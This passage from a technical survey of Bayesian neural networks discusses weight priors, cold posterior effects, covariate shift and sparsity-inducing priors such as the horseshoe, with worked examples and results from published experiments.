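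One could instead look for a prior that respects the symmetry and treats (1, 4) and (2, 2) alike. Kobialka and colleagues point out that such a prior would have to be proportional to $1/|w_1 w_2|$. This is again the log-uniform prior, applied to both weights, and Hron and colleagues showed that it generally gives no proper posterior.

Kobialka and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian with equal variances. It is unchanged by permutations and sign flips, and it breaks the rescaling symmetry in a useful way, by selecting balanced weights. They also studied how redundancy affects individual weights in a linear network with $M$ hidden units, $f(x) = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}\,x$. If the data fix the slope at $\beta$, the two weights of each unit have a covariance of $\beta/M$, and each weight's variance approaches its prior variance as $M$ grows. With a slope of 2 and 100 units, the covariance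 is 0.02. The distribution of each weight therefore stays close to its prior even though the data determine the function exactly.

They saw much the same thing in a ReLU network with four hidden layers, fitted to a small regression dataset. They drew ten million posterior samples from 10,000 separate runs of the sampler. Weights in the middle layers had marginal distributions close to their priors, while those in the first and last layers did not. The weights were still correlated in complicated ways, so the network had learned from the data, and what it learned was in their joint distribution. A prior belief about a function would have to be expressed there too. This is one reason some researchers adjust the weight prior until its functions resemble draws from a Gaussian process they have chosen, instead of trying to state beliefs about weights.

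### The most probable weights and the most probable function

Ordinary training with weight decay finds the most probable weights. The function they compute need not be the most probable function, even if every function has exactly one setting of the weights. Suppose the experimenter wants to rule out springs that shorten under a load, and therefore writes the stretch per unit load as $w = e^{\theta}$ with the prior $N(0, 1)$ on $\theta$. The most probable $\theta$ is 0, which means a stretch of 1. But a step of 0.1 in $\theta$ changes $w$ by 0.105 when it starts at $\theta = 0$ and by only 0.039 when it starts at $-1$. The same amount of probability covers a shorter interval of $w$ there, so its density is higher. The log density of $w$ is

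$$-\frac{\theta^2}{2} - \theta + \text{const},$$

where the second term comes from dividing by $dw/d\theta = e^{\theta}$. It peaks at $\theta = -1$, a stretch of 0.37.

With the two earlier measurements, the peaks are at 0.962 for $\theta$ and 0.910 for $w$. More data would bring them closer still, but large networks often have more weights than data points, and then the choice can matter more.

Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) asked in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* which of the two peaks people should look for. They noted that a suitable change of parametrisation can make any setting of the weights the most probable one, which is a strong argument against the usual practice. For a network with many weights, the log density of the function is

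$$\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\det \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^T J(x)\big] + \text{const},$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The extra term favours functions that change little when the weights change, and in the spring example it reduces to $-\theta$.

The average over $x$ requires a choice of inputs at which to compare functions. This choice determines the distance between two functions, and the density depends on that distance, so the most probable function also depends partly on an arbitrary choice. In a test on a synthetic problem with inputs between −1 and 1, comparing functions only between −0.1 and 0.1 made the predictions worse.

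Symmetries cause a more serious problem. If two hidden units have identical weights, changing a weight in one unit has the same effect as changing the matching weight in the other. The determinant is then zero, so the function has infinite density, however badly it fits the data. Qiu and colleagues proved that this happens at every setting of the weights that a symmetry leaves unchanged. With plain ReLU units the determinant is zero everywhere, because rescaling a unit never changes the function.

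An infinite density can be misleading, as in the model $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$ of how far a spring stretches. With a standard Gaussian prior on each weight, the density of the slope $w_1 w_2$ is infinite at zero, because so many pairs of weights have a product close to zero. The likelihood there is low but positive, so the posterior density is also infinite at zero. The function with the highest posterior density therefore predicts that the spring does not stretch, although fewer than one in 10,000 posterior draws has a slope within 0.01 of zero. The weights with the highest posterior density give a much more sensible slope of 0.91.

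Qiu and colleagues removed the infinities by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. For large networks they used an approximation that takes less computation, which adds small random noise to the weights and penalises the resulting change in the outputs. This approximation had lower error than ordinary training on seven of eight small regression datasets. When they fine-tuned a large image classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 96.3% to 96.4% and calibration error from 2.6% to 2.1%. On a synthetic problem, the exact version did better when they matched the prior and the noise level to the process that generated the data, but much worse when they assumed noise ten times too large.

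They concluded that the difference between the two peaks matters less without a well-motivated prior. They also doubted that dependence on the parametrisation is much of a practical problem, since people developed their training methods around the standard parametrisation.

Averaging over the whole posterior avoids the choice between the most probable weights and the most probable function, because the posterior predictive is the same whether we average over weights or over functions. Neither peak reliably approximates this average. In a problem where $e^{\theta}$ was the height of a bump, Qiu and colleagues found that the most probable function was the closer of the two only when the prior on $\theta$ was wide.

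## What the posterior does under standard weight priors

The standard Gaussian prior on weights favors functions that few people would find plausible, such as classifiers that put nearly every image in the same class. The data might correct this, since the posterior depends on the likelihood as well as the prior. Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, sampled from the posteriors of realistic networks to test this and reached opposite conclusions.

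### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior is the ordinary posterior raised to a power greater than one and rescaled so that the total probability is 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1 .$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. $T = 1$ gives the posterior of Bayes' rule, and as $T$ goes to zero only the peak remains. Setting $T = 0.1$ has the same effect as counting every data point ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten. For the spring, the mean stays at 0.914 and the standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.07, although there are no new measurements. If the prior and the likelihood are right, the lower temperature should make predictions worse on average.

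Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that lowering the posterior's temperature $T$ below 1 improved predictions. They used a ResNet-20, a 20-layer vision network, on CIFAR-10, with the prior $N(0, 1)$ on every weight. Their sampler follows gradients computed on small batches of data and adds random noise, so the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at its peak. At $T = 1$, the average of 27 sampled networks classified 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for one network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy improved clearly at temperatures below 0.1, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average beat both the $T = 1$ posterior and the single network. A second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

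A faulty sampler could produce the same pattern, so Wenzel and colleagues checked theirs. In small networks, on artificial data generated from the prior itself, it agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and $T = 1$ was best, as theory requires. For the large networks they used an identity. If $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ and the network has $d$ weights, then averaging over the cold posterior gives

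$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \nabla U(w)\big] = d\,T .$$

At $T = 1$ the measured ratio was 0.94 for the image network and 0.99 for the review network. These ratios are reassuring, but a sampler that never leaves one region of the posterior can also pass this test.

Researchers using variational inference had been cooling their posteriors for years, often without describing it that way, by multiplying the KL term of the evidence lower bound by a factor below one. Published factors range from 1/2 down to $10^{-5}$. Wenzel and colleagues show that with a factor of $T$, variational inference approximates a posterior in which only the likelihood is raised to the power $1/T$. Kingma and his co-authors did this with $T = 1/3$ when they divided the KL term of Gaussian dropout by three.

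The same change to ordinary dropout multiplies the weight decay by $T$. A network trained with a tenth of the weight decay that its prior requires could therefore be interpreted as having a cold posterior with $T = 0.1$, or an ordinary posterior with ten times the prior variance. The trained weights are the same in both cases.

### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) removed the sampler's shortcuts by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with gradients over the full training set, on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They used nearly the same ResNet-20, 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 training images and a prior variance of 1/5. Each sample required 70,248 gradient steps and took about an hour. They ran three chains (independent runs from different random starts), discarding the first 50 samples from each and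 keeping the next 240. Together, the chains processed the training set more than 60 million times, compared with 500 times for one ordinary network.

No diagnostic can prove that such a chain has reached the true posterior, but we can check whether different chains agree. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance of a quantity across all chains with its variance within a single chain. The ratio is close to 1 if the chains explore the same distribution. For the predicted probabilities, it was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. The ratio was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains had settled in different places. This may be partly because many weight settings compute the same function, and prediction only requires the functions to agree.

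The samples predicted well at $T = 1$. The table compares them with methods that need less computation, all without data augmentation (the usual random flips and shifts of training images). Agreement is the share of test images on which a method picks the same class as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average, and total variation is the distance between the two sets of class probabilities. The first row compares one chain with the other two.

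| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler, basic | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 |
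| Stochastic-gradient sampler, best match | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 |

Deep ensembles, which many people call non-Bayesian, came closer to the samples than variational inference did, and about as close as the basic sampler. Izmailov and colleagues did not test dropout, but in the smaller experiments described earlier, dropout matched sampled or exact posteriors poorly.

Izmailov and colleagues varied the variance of the prior over a wide range and found that it made surprisingly little difference. All the posteriors they sampled beat the single network, although very narrow priors reduced performance more than very wide ones, which hardly affected it. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, differences too small to choose between them.

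This robustness is odd because draws from wide priors look absurd. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior favors confident classifiers, which is consistent with the data because a large network can be confident and right on every training image. On a new image, some posterior samples are confidently right and others confidently wrong, but their average can still be well calibrated. On some test images, they found that a single chain moved back and forth between probabilities near 0 and near 1 for the correct class. They concluded that the architecture shapes the prior over functions more than the weight prior does.

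They also found no benefit from cooling. On the film reviews they tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T = 1$ had the best accuracy and log-likelihood. When they ran the code of Wenzel and colleagues with its default settings, accuracy at $T = 1$ was 85.5%, not the 81% originally reported, so the original result on reviews may depend partly on the settings used.

### Why cooling sometimes helps

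Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 with the same code, then looked for its cause. One possible cause was batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's outputs using the other images in the batch, so the likelihood of one image depends on the others. Filter response normalisation avoids this dependence. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Normalisation | Data augmentation | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ |
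|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling helped by about four points with augmentation and hurt without it, regardless of normalisation. Wenzel and colleagues had already run a version of this test in their appendix. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, their best accuracy was 87.8% at $T = 0.019$, compared with 87.1% at $T = 1$. The log-likelihoods were nearly equal, and they called the outcome slightly inconclusive.

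Augmentation is therefore the main cause of the original result on images. Izmailov and colleagues call the effect an artefact of augmentation, but this does not solve the practical problem. The best accuracy in the table comes from a cold posterior with augmentation, and people have good reasons to augment their images.

**How augmentation weakens the evidence.** The images in Wenzel and colleagues' experiment could flip and shift by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives $2 \times 9 \times 9 = 162$ versions of each photograph. Training picks one version at random each time, so on average the log-likelihood of a photograph is

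$$\frac{1}{162}\sum_{k=1}^{162} \log p(y \mid x_k, w) .$$

Each of the 162 augmented versions of an image counts as 1/162 of an observation. If they were separate photographs, each should count as a full observation, which a temperature of 1/162 applied only to the likelihood would achieve. Because they come from the same photograph, the right weight lies between 1/162 and 1, and nobody has a formula for it. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) analyses this softening of the likelihood and argues that cooling corrects for it.

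In 2021, Seth Nabarro and colleagues took a cleaner approach by writing down a proper likelihood for augmented data, which averages the network's outputs over the versions of an image before scoring the label. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Nabarro's group still found a cold posterior effect with augmentation and none without it, so miscounting is probably not the whole explanation.

Kapoor and colleagues trace part of the problem to the standard likelihood for classification, which has no parameter for label noise and can therefore overstate it. In regression, the noise precision $\tau$ is such a parameter, and raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power $1/T$ replaces $\tau$ with $\tau/T$. Someone who assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.5 when the true value is 0.05 can recover the right posterior with $T = 0.01$. Cooling the likelihood in this case corrects a wrong assumption about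 the noise, which is consistent with Bayesian inference.

To see how much label noise the classification likelihood allows for, suppose the prior makes every vector of class probabilities for one training image equally likely. After one label, the posterior over that vector is a Dirichlet distribution, and the average probability of the observed class is

$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

for $C$ classes, if only the likelihood has the power $1/T$. At $T = 1$ this is 2/11, or 18%, with ten classes, and 2% with a hundred. The model has seen the label and still thinks it is probably something else. At $T = 0.01$ the figures are 92% and 50%. The labels of CIFAR-10 are almost all correct, so the colder numbers describe them better.

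The calculation's weak point is its uniform prior over class probabilities. Real weight priors induce distributions that are far from uniform, and the wide ones strongly favour confident predictions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the actual posterior may be more or less confident than calculated. Their experiments are stronger evidence than the calculation. They replaced the standard likelihood with one that has an explicit setting for label noise, and at $T = 1$ it matched or exceeded the accuracy of cold posteriors, even with data augmentation.

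A prior might do the same job as a cold posterior, a possibility Marek and colleagues examine in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024). According to Arnstad and colleagues, Marek and colleagues also blame a model that underfits the data or overestimates the noise in the labels.

**Curated labels.** Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the way people build benchmark datasets also matters. Suppose $H$ people label each photograph and the curators discard it unless they all agree. If each person says "cat" with probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, then the photograph enters the dataset as a cat with probability

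$$p(y \mid x, w)^{H} .$$

If three labellers independently choose a label with probability 0.6 each, the probability that all three choose it is 0.216. With $H$ labellers, the correct likelihood is the single-label likelihood raised to the power $H$, so a model that ignores the curation should do better at a likelihood temperature of $1/H$. Aitchison also found that cooling helps less when the labels are noisy, as the argument predicts. But ten labellers would justify only $T = 0.1$, and Wenzel and colleagues still had better predictions at $T = 0.0001$ than at 1. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) attributes only part of the effect to curation. The effect also disappears without data augmentation, although the images are just as curated, which suggests the same conclusion.

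Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior contributed to the cold posterior effect, partly because the classifiers they drew from it were lopsided. Two of their other results fit this suspicion. The effect grew with network size, and as the training set of film reviews shrank, the sampled posterior's performance fell faster than the ordinary network's. Yet on CIFAR-10 the effect appeared at every prior variance they tried, and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs, with similar Gaussian priors, needed no cooling. So a Gaussian prior is not enough to cause the effect in these networks, though it may contribute.

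Noci and colleagues' *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the cold posterior effect with curation alone, with augmentation alone and with the prior alone, so the search for a single cause looks misguided. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that cooling can help only if the ordinary posterior underfits. Different causes can therefore produce the same effect by making the posterior fit the data too loosely.

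### Approximate inference as a cause

Crude approximations can also fit too loosely. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven practical approximate methods. Two were variational methods with independent Gaussians, one fitted a Gaussian at the trained weights, as in MacKay's work, and four trained a group of networks together while pushing apart either their weights or their outputs. They tested each method with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation to avoid confounding the results.

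Changing the prior barely changed the accuracy curves, although the four priors differ greatly in how often they produce very large weights. The inference method mattered much more. Cooling helped the two variational methods a lot, had mixed effects on the Gaussian fitted at the trained weights, and made little difference to the ensembles, which performed best overall. So the cold posterior effect can occur without augmentation when the approximation is poor.

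Cheng and colleagues point to another 2026 result, by Odgers and others, that independent Gaussians can overestimate the predictive variance. The earlier model with a hundred identical inputs, each with its own weight, shows how. Take 100 data points, $\tau = 1$ and $l = 1$. The data tightly constrain the sum of the weights but not how the sum divides among them. In the exact posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.995, but the weights are negatively correlated, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.10. The best independent Gaussians have a standard deviation of 0.0995 each, which is ten times too narrow for a single weight. Without the correlations, however, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.995, which is ten times too wide. Cooling to $T = 0.01$ divides every standard deviation by ten, which brings the sum back to 0.10 but makes each weight a hundred times too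 narrow.

In that model the prior and likelihood are fine and only the approximation is at fault, but a practitioner would see only that cooling improves predictions. Cheng and colleagues' finding that the choice of simple prior hardly matters also has limits. They fixed the settings of each prior, so they did not test its width, and they did not test dropout. They chose other settings by validation accuracy, which may favour classification over good uncertainty estimates. They advise choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on held-out data, and only then spending effort on choosing among simple priors. Gal and Ghahramani's tuning of $\tau$ on validation data was much the same kind of adjustment as tuning the temperature.

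### Inputs that never varied in training

In the table of methods above, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the best accuracy on ordinary images and the worst on corrupted ones. On the most strongly pixelated images, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that the prior does harm the posterior here.

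Suppose the spring experiment also records the room temperature as $x_2$, in degrees above 20, and that the laboratory was at exactly 20 degrees throughout. The model is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Since $x_2$ was always zero, the likelihood does not contain $w_2$, and the posterior splits into two factors:

$$p(w_1, w_2 \mid D) \;\propto\; \big[p(D \mid w_1)\,p(w_1)\big]\; p(w_2) .$$

The posterior of $w_2$ is the same as its prior, $N(0, 1)$. On a day at 22 degrees, the predicted stretch for a load of 1 is still 0.914, but its variance rises from 0.30 to 4.30. The increase is reasonable because the experimenter has no data on temperature.

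A network with hidden units behaves worse. For example, a ReLU unit that receives 1 from its other inputs outputs 1. If an input that was always zero in training now has the value 3, and its weight is drawn from $N(0, 1)$, the unit's average output rises to 1.76. A unit that receives −1 from its other inputs, and would otherwise output 0, now outputs 0.76 on average. The random weight's effect no longer averages to zero, so the mean prediction changes as well as the error bar.

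In MNIST, the pixels near the border are black in every training image, so the weights on them keep their prior distribution. If fog brightens 100 of these pixels to 0.5, a hidden unit's input gains a random term with variance $100 \times 0.25 = 25$ under a prior variance of 1. These random weights then mostly determine which units are on, and the layers above were not trained on such patterns. In one test on MNIST with fog or changed brightness, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior was no more accurate than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

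Ordinary training avoids this because only weight decay acts on such a weight and pulls it to zero, so the trained network ignores the pixel, as does an ensemble of ordinary networks. Under dropout, the fitted value $m$ also goes to zero, which puts both points of the approximating distribution $q$ at zero. Dropout is therefore robust to this kind of shift because it approximates the posterior badly. The same is probably true of some other methods that researchers had praised for coping with corrupted images.

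This can also happen with pixels that aren't black. If two neighbouring pixels were always equal in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution and adds noise to the network's output on any test image in which the pixels differ. Izmailov and colleagues proved more generally that whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation, the matching combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior. In convolutional networks, the same is true of the small patches that the kernel is applied to. Random noise in an image easily breaks such equations, while rotating or shifting the image tends to preserve them. Consistent with this, the sampled networks lost the most accuracy on noise and the least on rotations and shifts.

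Cooling gives only partial relief. At $T = 0.01$, accuracy improved on some kinds of noise but fell on images with changed brightness or added stripes, and the average on MNIST hardly moved. Izmailov and colleagues instead changed the prior of the first layer to

$$w \sim N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n x_n^T ,$$

where the inputs have been centred to mean zero, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs vary with variance $\sigma^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma^2 + \epsilon$. Along a direction in which they never vary, it is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the fog example adds a variance of 0.0025 instead of 25. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

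With this prior, the sampled networks performed close to deep ensembles on MNIST and CIFAR-10, particularly when the test images came from a different dataset. The prior worked less well for a convolutional network on MNIST, which needed a further adjustment, and the ordinary network still did better on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images.

The covariance-based prior also builds in the assumption that anything that never varied in training doesn't matter, which can be wrong. The assumption is sensible for the border of a photograph, but if a smoke sensor read zero throughout training, the network would confidently ignore its reading during a fire. The standard Gaussian prior at least leaves the model uncertain in that case.

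### Where the prior survives in the posterior

A border pixel is an extreme case of something that occurs throughout a large network. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per data point. Near a peak, the posterior is roughly a Gaussian with precision matrix

$$\tau J^T J + l^2 I .$$

If a small step in a direction $v$ changes none of the training outputs, then $Jv = 0$, and the posterior variance along $v$ is $1/l^2$, the same as under the prior. Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity. With 1,000 data points, one output and 100,000 weights, at least 99,000 independent directions have this property.

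Most of this freedom can be harmless. Moving weight between two copies of the same hidden unit changes no predictions, so it doesn't matter that the prior determines how they share it. Problems come from changes to the weights that leave the training outputs the same but alter predictions on new inputs, such as a change to the weight of a border pixel. Counting the undetermined weights doesn't distinguish these cases, so a posterior that looks almost like its prior may predict well on familiar images and badly on foggy ones.

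Kobialka and colleagues also show how the influence of the data spreads over the layers. The identity that Wenzel and colleagues used to check their sampler holds for each layer separately. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying any one layer by a positive number multiplies the output by that number, so the likelihood contributes equally to the identity in every layer. If layer $i$ has $d_i$ weights and length-scale $l_i$, it follows that

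$$l_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_i \rVert^2 - d_i$$

is the same for all layers. Under the prior alone this quantity is zero. The data therefore shift the scaled squared size of every layer by the same amount. If the shift is 20, a layer of 10,000 weights grows by 0.2% and one of 100 weights by 20%. This is probably one reason why the weights in large middle layers look untouched by the data. Biases break the symmetry, mostly in the first and last layers.

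Redundancy may even make the posterior easier to sample. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases gets stuck if all its units are off, because the gradient is then zero. For a single positive input and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, this happens with probability $2^{-M}$ for $M$ units, which is one in four for two units and about one in a thousand for ten. In experiments by Kobialka and colleagues with a fully connected and a convolutional network, predictions stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains. This agrees with a 2021 finding that the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix well, but predictions would also stop improving if all the chains missed the same region of the posterior.

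## Choosing better priors over weights

The posterior stays the same as the prior where the training data provide no information, so a better weight prior has to contain knowledge that the training data lack. Researchers have tried to get this knowledge from networks that already work, from the assumption that only a few inputs or units matter, and from other datasets. Some have also tuned the prior on the training data, which is riskier.

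### Copying the weights of trained networks

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of networks trained by gradient descent. They trained without weight decay, which amounts to using a flat prior, so that the prior would not shape the weights. They used a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

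The weights of the fully connected network had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. In the ResNet, the weights had somewhat heavy tails in the early layers and were nearly Gaussian in the later ones. In the convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a kernel were strongly correlated, and in the ResNet this correlation was stronger in later layers.

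To turn the correlation into a prior, Fortuin and colleagues gave the weights of each 3 × 3 kernel a joint Gaussian distribution in which the covariance of two weights at distance $d$ is

$$\sigma^2 \exp(-d/\rho), \qquad \sigma = \rho = 1 .$$

Adjacent weights then have a correlation of 0.37 and opposite corners 0.06. Kernels drawn from this prior tend to respond to smooth patches of an image. If all nine pixels of a patch are 1, the kernel's output has variance 25, compared with 4 for a checkerboard of 1 and −1. With independent weights, both variances are 9.

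They tested the priors by sampling the posterior with a stochastic-gradient method, running five chains for each setting. In fully connected networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the heavy-tailed priors (Laplace and Student-t) had lower test error and better log-likelihood than the Gaussian at $T = 1$, and cooling no longer helped. Calibration was worse with heavy tails on MNIST and better on FashionMNIST. In convolutional networks the heavy-tailed priors mostly did worse than the Gaussian, which is not what one would expect from the trained weights. The correlated prior did slightly better than independent weights in the small networks. Its advantage was larger in the ResNet at low temperatures, which made the cold posterior effect there a little larger.

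On nine small regression datasets, no prior was best overall. This is weak evidence either way, because the chains' results differed greatly. The ratio that should be close to 1 when chains explore the same distribution was between 1.5 and 2.5.

The gains also depend on good inference. Cheng and colleagues point out that when Fortuin's group repeated the ResNet experiment with independent-Gaussian variational inference, the choice of prior made little difference.

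Fortuin and colleagues looked at networks trained on MNIST before choosing a prior for MNIST, so the prior was not independent of the data. They describe the procedure as expectation maximisation with a person in the loop. Expectation maximisation alternates between inferring the weights under the current prior and refitting the prior to those weights. They accept that this risks overfitting but argue that they took only the general shape of the distribution from the trained weights. The argument is convincing, because choosing one of four families can carry at most two bits of information from the training set into the prior. A prior with a Gaussian centred on each trained weight would contain nearly everything the network had learned, and using it would count the data twice. For a new collection of photographs, the belief that kernels are smooth is an ordinary prior, because it comes from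 earlier data.

The more serious doubt is about what the trained weights measure. Without weight decay, a weight attached to a pixel that is always zero gets no gradient and keeps its random initial value. The histogram of a layer's weights then mixes small initial values with larger trained ones, which gives it heavy tails even if both parts are Gaussian. This may explain some of the heavy tails in the fully connected network, and gradient descent can also produce them. Arnstad and colleagues ask whether a prior should imitate the heavy tails or counteract them, and the histograms cannot settle this.

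### Sparsity through random scales

A different kind of knowledge is the belief that most weights, units or inputs are unnecessary, although nobody can say in advance which ones. Dropout, read as a prior, expresses this with scales that are either zero or a constant. The **horseshoe prior** uses continuous scales. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors*, gave all the weights coming into unit $j$ of a layer the distribution

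$$w_{jk} \sim N(0,\ g^2 r_j^2), \qquad r_j \sim C^+(0, 1), \qquad g \sim C^+(0, g_0) .$$

Here $g$ scales the whole layer and $r_j$ scales one unit. $C^+(0, b)$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. With $b = 1$, half of its draws are below 1, 6% are below 0.1 and 6% are above 10. A small $g$ pulls the whole layer towards zero, but the heavy tails allow a few units to have an $r_j$ large enough to offset this.

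The name comes from the shape of the resulting shrinkage. If the data alone would put a weight at $\hat w$ with precision $A$, and the prior variance is $v$, the posterior mean is

$$(1 - \kappa)\,\hat w, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{1 + A v} .$$

For the spring, $\hat w = 0.96$, $A = 20$ and $v = 1$, so $\kappa = 1/21$ and the posterior mean is 0.914, as before. A Gaussian prior with a fixed variance gives the same $\kappa$ to all weights that the data determine equally well. A horseshoe prior with a separate scale for each weight and $g^2A = 1$ gives $\kappa$ the prior density $1/\big(\pi\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}\big)$, which is high at both ends and low in the middle, like a horseshoe. Under this prior, about 20% of the weights keep over 90% of their fitted value and another 20% keep less than 10%.

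Ghosh and Doshi-Velez wanted the prior to determine the number of units. They drew twenty noisy points from $y = x^3$ and fitted networks with one hidden layer of 50, 100 or 1,000 units. With a Gaussian prior, the fit deteriorated quickly as the network grew, because the posterior uncertainty in so many weights stayed large. With a horseshoe prior, it deteriorated only slightly.

This may reflect the inference method as much as the prior. They used variational inference with independent distributions, the same approximation that made the predictive variance too large in the earlier model with a hundred identical inputs. A prior that switches off surplus units reduces this error, but with exact inference, a suitably scaled Gaussian prior might have been enough.

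The horseshoe also makes inference harder. A unit's weights must be tiny when its scale is small but can vary widely when its scale is large, so the posterior has a narrow funnel that samplers and simple approximations handle badly. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez therefore wrote each weight as $w_{jk} = g\,r_j\,\beta_{jk}$, with $\beta_{jk}$ a standard Gaussian that is independent of the scales under the prior. This form defines the same prior, but their approximation gave sparser solutions with it.

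How the weights are grouped determines what the prior switches off. *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care* (2019) gives each input one scale, shared by all the weights leaving it, so the fitted network indicates which patient measurements matter. The shrinkage has to be strong for this purpose, because large weights in later layers could amplify an irrelevant input whose own weights are merely small. The horseshoe is still in use, for example in *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026), which applies it to the weights of a generative network.

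**The Dirichlet scale mixture.** Arnstad and colleagues added competition between the weights of a unit. Each unit has a variance budget $g^2 r_j^2$, and random shares $a_{jk}$ that add up to 1 divide it among the incoming weights:

$$w_{jk} \sim N(0,\ g^2 r_j^2\, a_{jk}), \qquad (a_{j1}, \dots, a_{jK}) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha) .$$

When $\alpha$ is small, one or two inputs usually get nearly the whole budget. When $\alpha$ is very large, every weight gets $1/K$ of it, and with half-Cauchy scales the prior becomes the grouped horseshoe again. Arnstad and colleagues tested a version with half-Cauchy unit scales (the Dirichlet horseshoe) and one with Student-t unit scales, which have lighter tails. They also capped the variance at a random limit, because very large scales make sampling unstable.

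The user states a belief about sparsity through the layer scale. If $K_0$ of the $K$ inputs are probably relevant and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the recommended setting is

$$g_0 = \frac{K_0}{K - K_0}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N} .$$

With 4 relevant inputs out of 10, 100 data points and $\sigma = 1$, this gives 0.067. A doctor or an engineer might be able to guess the number of relevant inputs.

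The tests used networks with one hidden layer of 16 units and four chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples each. The Friedman data come from a known formula in which only five of the ten inputs affect the output. The Abalone data relate eight measurements of a shellfish to the number of rings in its shell. The table shows root mean squared errors. The "horseshoe" here has the same cap on its variance.

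| Prior | Friedman, 100 points | Friedman, 500 points | Friedman with correlated inputs, 100 points | Abalone, 10% of the data | Abalone, all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 1.15 | 2.55 | 2.92 | 1.99 |
| Horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 1.95 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.36 | 1.11 | 1.85 | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 1.89 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 2.70 | 1.96 |

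All three sparse priors beat the Gaussian by a wide margin when data were scarce, but the gap nearly closed with more data. None of the sparse priors was consistently best. Friedman's formula suits them, since half its inputs are irrelevant and the guess of four relevant inputs was close to the true number.

The Dirichlet shares made a clearer difference when Arnstad and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero. On Abalone, when they pruned each posterior sample separately, the error of the Dirichlet horseshoe hardly changed until about 90% of the weights were gone, while the error of the Gaussian and the ordinary horseshoe began to rise at 40–50%. Replacing the shares with independent random scales gave almost identical predictions but used more effective parameters, so the competition between weights mostly helps to compress the network.

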